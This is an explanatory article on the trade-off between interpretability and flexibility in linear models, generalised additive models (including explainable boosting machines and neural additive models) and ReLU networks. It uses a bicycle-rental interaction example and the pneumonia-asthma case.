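# Interpretability and flexibility in linear, additive and neural models, and designs that seek both

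## What interpretability, flexibility and feature interaction mean

A predictive model is a formula that turns a description of a case into an estimate of some outcome, such as the number of bicycles a city's hire scheme will rent out in a given hour or the probability that a patient has a disease. In machine learning, a computer sets the formula's adjustable numbers from past cases. Some models are simple enough that a person can tell from these numbers how the model uses each piece of information. Others can capture a much wider range of patterns but contain thousands to billions of numbers whose individual meaning is hard to state. Researchers usually call the first kind interpretable and the second flexible, and they have proposed many designs intended to be both. How far such a design can succeed depends on what the two words mean and on interaction between inputs, where the two properties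 conflict most directly.

### Features, weights and errors

A feature is one input variable of a model. For bicycle hire the features might be the hour of the day, the temperature, and whether the day is a working day. A weight is a number, learned in training, that multiplies an input or an intermediate value. The linear model is the simplest one that has both:

prediction = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

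Here the x's are features, the w's are weights and b is a constant. If x₁ is the temperature in degrees and w₁ is 5, each extra degree adds 5 rentals to the prediction.

Training is a search for weights that make the predictions fit past cases with known outcomes. The average misfit on those cases, often the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, is the training error. Users care more about how well the model predicts new cases, so analysts set some cases aside before training and compute the same average on them, called the test error. The two errors can differ widely. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, compares the situation with a student who memorises the answers to past exam papers and answers repeated questions perfectly but cannot answer new ones. A model overfits in this way when it fits chance patterns in its training cases.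 A model that is too rigid to capture the pattern even in its training cases underfits, and both errors are then high and close together.

### Flexibility

The flexibility of a model class is the set of functions it can represent, where a model class is all the models that share one formula and differ only in their learned numbers. With a single feature, the linear class contains every straight line and nothing else. Polynomials of degree up to two are more flexible because they include parabolas as well as straight lines. A polynomial of high enough degree can pass through every training point if no two points share the same x. The number of weights is a poor measure of flexibility because w₁·w₂·x has two weights but represents exactly the same lines as w·x.

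Enlarging a class of functions can never raise the lowest achievable training error, because the larger class still contains every function in the smaller one. Test error, however, can rise. It often falls at first, as the class becomes able to express the real pattern, and rises later, when the extra freedom is used to fit noise. The turning point depends on the pattern, the noise and the number of cases, so a more flexible class is not necessarily more accurate. Deep neural networks, which pass their inputs through many layers of weighted sums, can fit even arbitrary outcomes, yet in practice they often predict new cases well. *Generalization* concludes that their training error alone is weak evidence of whether they will predict new cases well or badly.

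### Interaction

Consider a hire scheme with two features that take two values each. The figures are fictitious.

| | 8 am | 1 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | 400 rentals | 200 rentals |
| Day off | 100 rentals | 300 rentals |

This pattern occurs in real data. In the Bike Sharing dataset, a public set of rental records that researchers often use to test models, rentals peak during the morning and evening commutes on working days and have one broad peak around midday on days off. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) plots both curves.

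Whether 8 am brings more rentals than 1 pm has no answer until someone names the kind of day. This is an interaction: the effect of one feature on the output depends on the value of another. A formal version appears in the work of the statistician Jerome Friedman. As Friedman (2024), in *Function Trees*, puts it, a function f has no interaction between xᵢ and xⱼ if one can write it as

f(x) = g(x without xᵢ) + h(x without xⱼ)

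where g may use every feature except xᵢ, and h every feature except xⱼ. If no such g and h exist, the two features interact.

Applying the definition directly is awkward, since it would mean ruling out every possible g and h. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, describe an easier test on four points that form the corners of a rectangle. Hold all other features fixed and choose two values for each of the two features under study. Compute the change in the output along one side of the rectangle, then along the opposite side, and subtract. For the bicycle table:

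- on a working day, 8 am minus 1 pm is 400 − 200 = 200;
- on a day off, 8 am minus 1 pm is 100 − 300 = −200;
- the difference of these differences is 200 − (−200) = 400.

The result is not zero, so hour and working day interact.

It is worth seeing why the test agrees with the definition. Suppose f does split into g + h. A change in xᵢ leaves g as it was, so the whole change in the output comes from h. Since h does not contain xⱼ, that change is the same at every value of xⱼ, and the difference of differences is zero. Now suppose instead that the difference of differences is zero for every rectangle. Pick a reference value a for xᵢ and c for xⱼ. With the other features held fixed, a zero result rearranges to

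f(xᵢ, xⱼ) = f(a, xⱼ) + [f(xᵢ, c) − f(a, c)]

The first term on the right does not involve xᵢ and the bracket does not involve xⱼ, so this is the split in the definition. For smooth functions, shrinking the rectangle turns the test into a check of the mixed second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, and xᵢ and xⱼ interact exactly when this derivative is non-zero somewhere.

Two features interact if any rectangle is non-zero, so finding a single zero does not rule out an interaction. The result can also depend on the values at which the other features are held fixed. For example, hour and working day might interact in summer and hardly at all in winter. A thorough check of one pair therefore has to cover every combination of values of the other features. With 20 features of two values each, that is 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. Tsang and colleagues' detection method checks only two, taken from the case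 under study and a neutral baseline, because they assume that interactions that need a mixture of the two are unlikely.

*Feature Interaction*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's book *Interpretable Machine Learning*, splits a two-feature prediction into a constant, one term for each feature and one term for the interaction. If the constant is the 300 rentals at 1 pm on a day off, moving to 8 am subtracts 200 and moving to a working day subtracts 100. Without an interaction, 8 am on a working day would have 300 − 200 − 100 = 0 rentals. The table has 400, so the interaction term is 400.

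An interaction between features need not be a product of them. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (2021) gives the example of sin(x₁ + x₂), and describes the non-additive definition of interaction as the most common formal one. Interaction is also different from correlation. Every day has an 8 am and a 1 pm, so the hour carries no information about whether the day is a working day, yet the two interact.

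Whether two features interact also depends on the scale of the output. If a working day doubled rentals at every hour, hour and working day would interact in the count of rentals but not in its logarithm, because doubling a count adds a constant to its logarithm. Some models therefore add contributions on a transformed scale. No increasing transformation can remove the interaction in the bicycle table, because such transformations preserve order, and 8 am has more rentals than 1 pm on working days but fewer on days off.

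The order of an interaction is the number of features involved. Three features interact if one cannot write the function as a sum of three parts, each omitting a different one of the features. For example, if rain flattens the commuter peak on working days but does not affect the midday peak on days off, then hour, working day and rain form an interaction of order three. Every pair of them then interacts too. Friedman warns that a model that excludes higher-order interactions can lose accuracy where they are substantial, and can also mislead its reader about lower-order ones, because the apparent joint effect of two features then changes with a third that is not shown.

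### Interpretability

Interpretability has no definition of comparable precision. Lipton (2018), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers used the word for several distinct properties. One is simulatability: a person can take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Another is decomposability, where each input, weight and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own, even if the whole is too large to hold in mind. (He also lists transparency of the training procedure, such as a proof that training reaches a unique solution.)

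A model can have parts that are easy to describe but be hard to simulate as a whole, or the reverse. In a linear model with 10,000 meaningful features, each weight has a plain description, but nobody can work through the sum by hand. A compact neural network might be easier to simulate. For this reason, Lipton rejects the blanket claim that linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. He also cautions against taking a weight's meaning for granted. The weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy or immunodeficiency.

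In post-hoc explanation, an analyst trains a model without regard to readability and then extracts an account of it, for example by fitting a small linear model to the large model's outputs around one case. The large model keeps its accuracy, but the account may be wrong about it. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes predictive accuracy, which is how well the model captures the data, from descriptive accuracy, which is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. Direct reading, which means answering a question about a model from its own fitted weights or curves, removes the main source of descriptive error because it doesn't rely on a second model, though a person can still misread a curve.

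Whether direct reading is possible depends on what one wants to know. The 2026 paper with the bicycle curves defines three properties for comparing additive models with their extensions. Slightly widened, they give three reading questions that apply to any model:

1. What does a feature contribute to this prediction? The answer is one number per feature, and together with a constant the numbers add up to the model's output for that input.
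2. How does the prediction change if the feature changes? Here xᵢ moves by some amount Δ while every other feature stays fixed, and the answer is f(x with xᵢ + Δ) − f(x).
3. What holds of the feature for every input? The paper's own case is monotonicity, that is, whether raising xᵢ always raises the prediction, whatever the other features are.

Suppose that a model reproduces the bicycle table exactly. Moving from 8 am to 1 pm then changes the prediction by −200 on a working day and +200 on a day off, so the effect of the move depends on the type of day. The general claim "the prediction falls between 8 am and 1 pm" is false, and we had to check both rows of the table to establish this. With 20 interacting features, there would be far too many rows to inspect.

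A feature's contribution to a prediction causes the most difficulty. In the rental example, the prediction rises from 300 at 1 pm on a day off to 400 at 8 am on a working day. Changing the hour first gives −200 for the hour and then +300 for the working day. Changing the day first gives −100 for the working day and then +200 for the hour. Both orders add up to +100, but the hour's contribution is negative in the first and positive in the second. The order matters only because the two features interact. Part of the prediction belongs to them jointly, and dividing it between them requires a convention that the model does not supply.

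All three answers describe the model. A predicted change of −200 is how much the formula's output changes when someone edits one input. Concluding that the same change would happen in the city requires further evidence about causes.

### The claimed trade-off

A model without interactions makes all three questions easy, but it must be wrong wherever the outcome depends on interactions. This leads to the common claim that interpretability and accuracy trade off against each other. Murdoch and colleagues make a moderate version of the claim, that constraining a model so people can read it shrinks the set of available functions, which can lower predictive accuracy when the underlying relationship is complex. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote more bluntly in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity are in conflict. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, denies this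 for most tabular data with noisy outcomes, and *Improving Explanations* (2026) describes the existence of the trade-off as contentious. When there is a loss of accuracy, it can be small. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for an opaque model and 0.900 for an additive model built from smooth curves. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) The measured loss also depends on which interpretable model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets and found a predictable ranking among them on regression tasks, where the outcome is a quantity, so a study that uses a weak interpretable method will overstate the loss.

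## How linear and additive models are read, and what they miss

### Linear and logistic regression

A reader can answer all three reading questions directly from a linear regression, which has one weight per feature. If the temperature is 12 degrees and its weight is 5, as in the earlier example, temperature contributes 5 × 12 = 60 rentals to the prediction. Three more degrees would add 15 rentals, whatever the hour or type of day, because every other term in the sum stays the same. Since the weight is positive, raising the temperature raises the prediction for every possible input. In general, the three answers for feature i are wᵢxᵢ, wᵢΔ for a change of Δ, and the sign of wᵢ.

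A feature's contribution depends on where its scale starts. If temperature is measured in Fahrenheit, the same day is 53.6 degrees, the weight is about 2.78 and the contribution is 149 rentals, with a smaller constant to make up the difference. Analysts therefore often measure contributions from the feature's average. If the average is 15 degrees Celsius, today's temperature contributes 5 × (12 − 15) = −15 rentals in either unit. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) separates the global reading of a linear model, its list of weights, from the local reading, which multiplies each weight by the feature's value in the case at hand. The two can rank features differently, because a feature with a large weight contributes little when its value is near the reference point, whether that is zero or the average.

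Logistic regression uses the same sum for yes-or-no outcomes. If P is the probability of a yes, the model is

ln(P / (1 − P)) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₚxₚ

The ratio P / (1 − P) is the odds, and its logarithm is the log-odds. The probability is P = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is the sum on the right. Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.5, and log-odds of about −2.2 to a probability of 0.1. A weight of 0.7 adds 0.7 to the log-odds for each unit of its feature, which multiplies the odds by e^0.7, or about 2. The three reading questions therefore have the same answers on the log-odds scale as in linear regression. The sign of a weight also gives the direction of its effect on the probability, because the probability always rises with the log-odds.

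Both models assume that a feature changes the sum in one direction at a constant rate. *GLM, GAM and more*, another chapter of Molnar's book, gives a counterexample in which his desire to cycle rises with temperature up to a point, then levels off and falls. A single weight cannot represent this pattern. An analyst who expects it can add a column for the squared temperature, but has to guess the shape beforehand.

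### From weights to curves

The generalised additive model, or GAM, learns the shape from the data. Hastie and Tibshirani (1986), in *Generalized Additive Models*, replaced each product wᵢxᵢ by a function of the same feature:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the predicted mean of the outcome, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a shape function, the learned curve that gives one feature's contribution. The link function g is fixed in advance. It usually leaves the mean unchanged when the outcome is a quantity, and it can convert a probability into log-odds. If every f is a straight line, the GAM is a linear or logistic regression.

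An additive model is still simple to read. Feature i contributes fᵢ(xᵢ), and if it moves by Δ, the sum changes by fᵢ(xᵢ + Δ) − fᵢ(xᵢ). Unlike in a linear model, the reader needs to know the feature's starting value to work out this change, but still doesn't need the value of any other feature. For example, three more degrees might add 15 rentals on a cool day and subtract 20 on a hot one. If the curve of fᵢ never falls, raising feature i never lowers the prediction for any input. A model with 20 features can be shown completely with 20 plots and a constant.

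One ambiguity remains because adding any number to one curve and subtracting it from another leaves every prediction unchanged, as Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) point out in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*. A bicycle model with a constant of 0 and contributions of 300 for a working day and 200 for a day off is the same function as one with a constant of 250 and contributions of +50 and −50. Fitting programs remove this freedom by centring each curve, which means subtracting its average over the training cases and adding that average to the constant. A positive contribution is then one above the curve's average. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026), a paper on modelling earthquake damage to the ground, illustrates the need for centring with two models that have the same total score but different scores in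 each term.

Curves can show patterns that a single weight cannot, such as the thresholds, effects that level off, and U-shaped risks that Chang (2026) lists in *Additive Logistic Models as Interpretable Likelihood-Ratio Scores for AUC-Based Classification*. Chang warns that switching from lines to curves does not guarantee a better ranking of cases. He expects a gain where the true pattern is nonlinear and close to additive, and little or none where straight lines already order the cases well.

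### Three ways to fit the curves

With a single feature, one could estimate the curve at any point by averaging the outcomes of nearby cases. With many features, this fails because almost no cases are close in all of them at once. For ten features, a box that spans a tenth of each feature's range covers one ten-billionth of the space. This problem was Hastie and Tibshirani's main reason for an additive model, which smooths along only one feature at a time.

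Their fitting method, backfitting, comes from earlier work by Friedman and Werner Stuetzle. It goes as follows:

1. Set the constant to the average outcome and every curve to zero.
2. Take one feature. From each outcome, subtract the constant and the current contributions of all the other features. What is left is the partial residual, the part that this feature still has to account for.
3. Plot the partial residuals against the feature and draw a smooth curve through them. This replaces the feature's old curve.
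4. Do the same for each remaining feature, then start again with the first, until the squared error stops falling.

The third step can use any method that smooths a scatter of points. Hastie and Tibshirani mostly fitted short straight lines to a moving window of neighbouring points. A very narrow window reproduces chance fluctuations and a very wide one gives a single straight line, so they chose the width by leaving out each point in turn and checking how well the others predicted it. Splines became the standard alternative. These are curves made of polynomial pieces, one for each interval of the feature, usually fitted with a penalty on excessive bending. If the smoother is an ordinary straight-line fit, backfitting gives the usual linear regression.

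Fitting probabilities requires an extra loop, because the log-odds of an outcome of exactly 0 or 1 are infinite and cannot be plotted. Given current log-odds s and the corresponding probability P for a case with outcome y, Hastie and Tibshirani substitute s + (y − P) / (P(1 − P)), a straight-line approximation to the outcome on the log-odds scale. They run backfitting on these values with weights P(1 − P), update s and P from the new curves, and repeat. On records of 306 breast cancer patients, with age, year of operation and number of affected lymph nodes as features, a linear logistic model accounted for 7% of the deviance in five-year survival (deviance is the counterpart of squared error in linear regression). Three curves accounted for 13%, measured on the same cases used to fit them.

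The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, builds its curves out of decision trees. A small tree on one feature cuts the feature's range at a few thresholds and outputs a constant for each interval. As *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes, the algorithm fits a small tree on the first feature to the model's current errors and adds only a small fraction of its output, such as 1%, to the model. It then recomputes the errors, does the same for the second feature, and keeps cycling through the features, for 5,000 rounds in the settings that the paper recommends for best accuracy. Backfitting refits a whole curve at each visit, but the EBM's steps are so small that the order of the features hardly matters, and two features with overlapping information share the credit instead of the first one getting it all.

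An EBM can contain a great many trees, but readers don't have to look at them. Each tree uses only one feature, so all the trees for that feature add up to a single step-shaped curve, which the program stores as a lookup table. To make a prediction, the program looks up one number per feature, adds them and undoes the link function. It also repeats the fit on random resamples of the data and averages the results (bagging). The spread between repetitions indicates how uncertain each part of a curve is. In *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines*, Fang, Tan and colleagues (2026) replace this computationally demanding repetition with a formula. They change the algorithm to take a moving average of trees instead of a sum, and prove that its predictions follow a normal distribution in large samples.

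In a neural additive model (NAM), each shape function is a small neural network that receives one feature. In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) used networks with either three layers of 64, 64 and 32 units or one layer of 1,024. Training adjusts all the networks together to reduce the error of their sum. Their weights would be hard to interpret, but one can instead plot each network's output for every value of its feature. Agarwal and colleagues stress that these plots describe exactly how the model computes its predictions.

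The networks did not easily fit abrupt jumps. In a test on 100 points with randomly chosen probabilities, networks of standard units learned a smooth curve even though they were large enough to fit every point. The solution was a unit that multiplies its input by e^w instead of by the learned number w, so that a small change in w can produce a very steep slope. According to Zhang and colleagues, later work found that standard units do better in practice.

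The original 2020 results compared NAMs with five other methods. The first two columns are classification scores (higher is better), and the other two are root-mean-square errors (lower is better).

| Model | Intensive-care deaths | Card fraud | California house prices | Credit scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 0.791 | 0.975 | 0.728 | 4.344 |
| Single decision tree | 0.768 | 0.956 | 0.720 | 4.900 |
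| NAM | 0.830 | 0.980 | 0.562 | 3.490 |
| EBM | 0.835 | 0.976 | 0.557 | 3.512 |
| Boosted trees over all features | 0.844 | 0.981 | 0.532 | 3.345 |
| Fully connected network | 0.832 | 0.978 | 0.492 | 3.324 |

The NAM and EBM performed about equally well, as expected of two ways to fit the same formula. Replacing lines with curves brought most of the gain on three of the four datasets. The clearest remaining gap is in house prices, where the NAM's error was 14% higher than the full network's. Location probably explains part of this gap. The NAM's curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles, but it has to add the same premium to every house at a given longitude, whatever its latitude.

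Researchers have since proposed many other ways to fit the curves. Neural basis models, for example, build all the curves from one shared set of basic functions, which makes the model much smaller when there are many features. *BAM* (2026) argues that most of these methods let the curves take any form, which can make them hard to interpret, so it restricts its curves to a compact formula.

### The pneumonia model

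The best-known case for reading a model before using it comes from medicine. In the mid-1990s a research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method, which produced readable rules, learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die.

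The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was lower than the general population's. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. A program that used the pattern to decide on admission would have sent home asthmatic patients, who had survived because they were admitted. The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, but could not tell what other patterns like it the networks had learned. They therefore chose logistic regression, in which the asthma weight was easy to find and change.

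Twenty years later, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) returned to one of the datasets, which had 14,199 patients and 46 features. Their model had a curve for each feature and ten terms for pairs of features. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.854 for the curves alone, 0.849 for the better of two opaque tree-based methods and 0.843 for logistic regression. These differences are small, but on this task the readable model did no worse than the tree-based ones.

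The asthma term was again negative, meaning lower risk. So were the terms for chronic lung disease and for a history of chest pain, which nobody had noted in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that, as with asthma, the cause is earlier and more aggressive care. Caruana writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, an AAAS conference abstract, that the old neural network had probably learned the chest-pain effect too. It went unnoticed because the rule-based method happened to have no rule about chest pain.

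A user can repair such a term without retraining the model or changing its other terms, by setting it to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. It is harder to know which terms need repair, because the plot for asthma looks just like the plot for a factor that really protects patients, and only someone who knows how hospitals treat asthma can tell the difference. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading any of the curves causally, since retraining with a feature added or removed would change the curves of features correlated with it.

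The age curve is flat at −0.27 up to age 50, crosses zero at about 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. If we ignore the pair terms that include age, moving from 70 to 86 adds 0.35 to the log-odds of death, which multiplies the odds by about 1.4. The curve also has small jumps at 67 and 86. The first might reflect retirement and a change of health insurance. The second might be an artefact, because there are fewer patients of that age and the uncertainty is larger. Curves from splines were smoother and missed these details, and the spline model's accuracy was closer to that of logistic regression. The heart-rate curve looked odd because the dataset has no heart rates between 40 and 120; whoever recorded them had entered normal values as 0.

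### What no additive model can fit

GAMs built from splines, trees or networks all use the same additive formula, so they share its main limitation. Suppose a GAM has to fit the bicycle table (the "actual" rows below) and all four combinations are equally common. Backfitting starts with the average, 250. The partial residuals for working days are 150 and −50, which average 50, and those for days off average −50. Subtracting these averages leaves residuals of +100 and −100 at 8 am, and −100 and +100 at 1 pm. Both pairs average zero, so the curve for the hour is flat and the algorithm stops.

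| | 8 am | 1 pm |
|---|---|---|
| Working day: actual | 400 | 200 |
| Working day: additive fit | 300 | 300 |
| Day off: actual | 100 | 300 |
| Day off: additive fit | 200 | 200 |

The hour changes rentals by 200 on both kinds of day, but in opposite directions, so this model gives it no effect.

To see that no other additive model does better, let s be +1 on a working day and −1 on a day off, and let t be +1 at 8 am and −1 at 1 pm. The table is then exactly

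rentals = 250 + 50s + 0t + 100st

A curve over a feature with only two values is always a straight line, so every additive model of this table has the form a + bs + ct. Its mean squared error over the four cells is

(250 − a)² + (50 − b)² + (0 − c)² + 100²

There are no cross terms, because s, t and st each average zero over the cells, and so does the product of any two of them. Training can bring the first three squares to zero but cannot change the fourth, so the root-mean-square error of an additive model cannot fall below 100. The variance of the table is 50² + 100² = 12,500. The additive fit accounts for 2,500 of this, so its R-squared (the share of the variance that a model accounts for) is 0.2.

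The flat curve also depends on how often each combination occurs. If five days in seven are working days, the average is 314 rentals at 8 am and 229 at 1 pm, and the best additive model predicts 86 more rentals at 8 am than at 1 pm on every day of the week. That is less than half the true difference on working days and has the wrong sign on days off. The root-mean-square error falls slightly, to 90, but the error in each day-off cell rises from 100 to 143. Because an additive curve averages over the mix of cases in the data, it fits the less common kind of case worst.

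The same argument works for any number of features and any shape of curve. Let F(x) be the true average outcome for input x, and suppose first that the features are statistically independent. The best additive fit A(x) starts from the overall average and adds, for each feature, the difference between the average outcome at that feature's value and the overall average. The remainder I(x) = F(x) − A(x) is the interaction part. It averages zero whenever one holds a single feature fixed, just as the errors in the bicycle table cancel along each row and column. That makes it uncorrelated with any function of one feature, and so with any sum of such functions. For every additive model a(x) it follows that

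average of (F − a)² = average of (A − a)² + average of I²

Better curves and more data can shrink the first term on the right but not the second, which is the variance of the interaction part and a lower bound on the error. Mathematicians call A the orthogonal projection of F onto the additive functions because it is the additive function nearest to F, just as the foot of a perpendicular is the nearest point on a line. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* contains a proof, and *Additive models in high dimensions* proved a more general result earlier. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (2019) splits I into separate parts for pairs, triples and larger groups of features.

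Fang and colleagues show that when the true relationship is additive and its curves have bounded slopes, the mean squared error of their method shrinks in proportion to p·n^(−2/3) for p features and n cases, so eight times as many cases cut it to a quarter. If the true relationship contains an interaction, more data still reduces this estimation error, but not the error that comes from leaving the interaction out. Random variation in the outcomes adds further error that no model can remove.

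An additive model's error floor depends on the problem. At one extreme, the target is the product x₁x₂ of two independent features that both average zero. For any fixed x₁ the product averages zero over x₂, and the reverse also holds, so both curves are flat and the best additive model is a constant. At the other extreme are problems like the pneumonia data, where the ten pair terms raised the AUC by only 0.003. Hastie and Tibshirani note that a unique best additive approximation exists whether or not the truth is additive, so backfitting can converge just as smoothly when the model is badly wrong. *GLM, GAM and more* recommends adding an interaction term and checking whether predictions improve on unseen data.

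Real features are rarely independent. An opaque model still has a best additive approximation, with some minimum error, but simple averages no longer find either. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* tested this on 13 real datasets by measuring how well a sum of averaged curves reproduced an opaque model. If the features had been independent, no additive summary could have done better, but 48% of those the paper built with other methods did. Correlated features also let quite different sets of curves produce almost the same predictions.

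Dependence between features can even keep an interaction from affecting the error at all. If the bicycle data contained no working-day mornings, an additive model would fit the other three cells perfectly but predict 0 rentals for the missing cell instead of 400. The interaction term in Molnar's decomposition accounts for that difference. *Predicting Unseen Scientific Interactions* (2026) notes more generally that many functions agree on all the combinations in the training data and still imply different interactions elsewhere. The floor applies to the average error over the kinds of cases in the data, and a model can be much less accurate on other kinds.

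### Product columns

The floor applies to a model that is additive in the original features, and an analyst is free to add new ones. Let "working" be 1 on a working day and 0 otherwise, let "morning" be 1 at 8 am and 0 at 1 pm, and add a third column that contains their product. A linear model can now reproduce the bicycle table exactly, with the terms of Molnar's decomposition as its weights:

rentals = 300 − 100·working − 200·morning + 400·working·morning

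The weight of −200 for "morning" is now its effect on a day off. On a working day the effect is −200 + 400 = +200. The answer to the second reading question again depends on another feature, and the weight of "morning" alone no longer answers the third. That weight also depends on an arbitrary choice of coding. With the +1 and −1 coding, the hour had a weight of 0, although the two formulas make identical predictions.

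Adding powers and products of features to a linear model can greatly improve its fit on real bicycle data. *Extensions of Linear Regression Models*, a set of teaching slides from the SLDS group at LMU Munich, reports an R-squared of 0.85 for a plain linear model, 0.87 with powers of single features and 0.96 with products of features. Adjusted for the number of weights, R-squared is 0.84 for the plain model and 0.93 for the one with products. According to the slides, the extra weights also make the model harder to interpret.

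Hastie and Tibshirani extend the idea to GAMs by fitting a curve to the product column. For the breast cancer data, they also quote a formula that other statisticians had built by hand, which includes a product of age and year of operation. It explained 15% of the deviance, slightly more than the 13% explained by the three curves. But a curve over x₁x₂ covers only one kind of interaction, because it must give (2, 6) and (3, 4) the same value. Someone also has to choose the pairs. The 46 pneumonia features form 1,035 pairs, so later methods search for useful ones automatically.

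### The choice of scale

A GAM adds up feature contributions on the scale of its link function, and effects that are additive on that scale are usually not additive on others. For example, a logistic model might give two patients probabilities of 0.50 and 0.90 because their features differ. If the same change in one feature then adds one unit of log-odds for each patient, the first patient's probability rises by 23 percentage points to 0.73, and the second's by 6 points to 0.96. The feature interacts with the others in probability even though it does not in log-odds.

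Even though the model is additive, a reader who wants answers in probabilities therefore needs to know all of a patient's feature values. In the pneumonia model, going from age 70 to 86 adds 0.35 to every patient's log-odds of death, again leaving aside the pair terms. This raises a 10% risk of death to about 14%, and a 50% risk to about 59%. Both risks rise because the link function is increasing, but they rise by different amounts.

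Effects that add up as probabilities may also fail to add up in log-odds. Suppose each of two risk factors adds 20 percentage points to a base risk of 10%, so the probability is 0.1 with neither factor, 0.3 with either one alone and 0.5 with both. In log-odds, the first factor adds 1.35 when the second is absent but only 0.85 when it is present, so a logistic GAM cannot fit these probabilities exactly.

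Hastie and Tibshirani still give two reasons to prefer log-odds for probabilities. A probability must stay between 0 and 1, but log-odds can take any value, as can a sum of curves. The base rate of a disease also enters the log-odds as a separate constant, which is convenient when doctors already know the risk in a population and want to find out what modifies it.

For counts such as bicycle rentals, the usual link is the logarithm, which turns a sum of contributions into a product of factors. Like any increasing transformation, it cannot remove the interaction in the bicycle table. Poisson regression, the standard method for counts, sets the factors so that the row and column totals of the fit match those of the data. The totals are 600 for working days, 500 for 8 am and 1,000 for the whole table, so the fitted value for 8 am on a working day is 600 × 500 / 1,000 = 300. The other cells come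 out at 300, 200 and 200, as they did without the link.

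## How fully connected networks represent interactions, and why their weights are hard to read

A product column lets a linear model fit the bicycle table, but an analyst has to know which two features to multiply. A fully connected network can learn this kind of joint term during training without anyone naming the features. However, its weights don't have the same simple link to effects.

### A hidden layer

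The network consists of units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the total. The most common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all others unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit in the first hidden layer therefore computes

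h = ReLU(b + a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₚxₚ)

where the a's are weights and b is the bias. The prediction is a constant plus a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer. Without the nonlinear function, extra layers would add nothing, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is just another weighted sum of the features.

Let w be 1 on a working day and 0 on a day off, and let m be 1 at 8 am and 0 at 1 pm. One ReLU is enough to fit the bicycle table exactly:

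rentals = 300 − 100w − 200m + 400·ReLU(w + m − 1)

| | w + m − 1 | ReLU | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day off, 1 pm | −1 | 0 | 300 |
| Working day, 1 pm | 0 | 0 | 300 − 100 = 200 |
| Day off, 8 am | 0 | 0 | 300 − 200 = 100 |
| Working day, 8 am | 1 | 1 | 300 − 100 − 200 + 400 = 400 |

The bias of −1 works as a threshold. The sum rises above zero only when it is both a working day and a morning, so the unit switches on only for the commuter peak. In a strict fully connected network, the other two terms also pass through hidden units, as −100·ReLU(w) and −200·ReLU(m). This doesn't change the predictions, because w and m are never negative.

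For features that are only ever 0 or 1, ReLU(w + m − 1) equals the product w·m. For features with values in between it does not: at w = m = 0.5 the product is 0.25 and the unit gives 0. More units can close this gap. The identity

x₁x₂ = ¼[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]

turns a product into two squares, each of which is a curve over a single weighted sum. A ReLU unit adds one bend to such a curve, so a handful of units can trace a parabola with short straight pieces. If both features lie between 0 and 1 and each piece is 0.1 wide, 40 units reproduce the product to within 0.001.

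### What universal approximation promises

The same idea extends beyond products. Any polynomial in the features is a weighted sum of powers of weighted sums, and ReLU units can approximate each power. Polynomials can in turn approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded range as closely as desired. So for every such function and every tolerance, there is a network with one hidden layer that stays within that tolerance everywhere on the range. This is the universal approximation theorem, first proved in several versions around 1990. No such theorem holds for additive models, whose error cannot fall below the variance of the interaction part.

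The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist if the network may be as large as necessary, but it gives no useful limit on the size. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved that when enough points are given random yes-no labels, then with high probability no choice of weights in a network of fixed size classifies more than three quarters of them correctly. The theorem also does not establish what the network predicts outside the range, or whether training will find the right weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, distinguish the functions that a network can express from the much smaller set that it is likely to learn.

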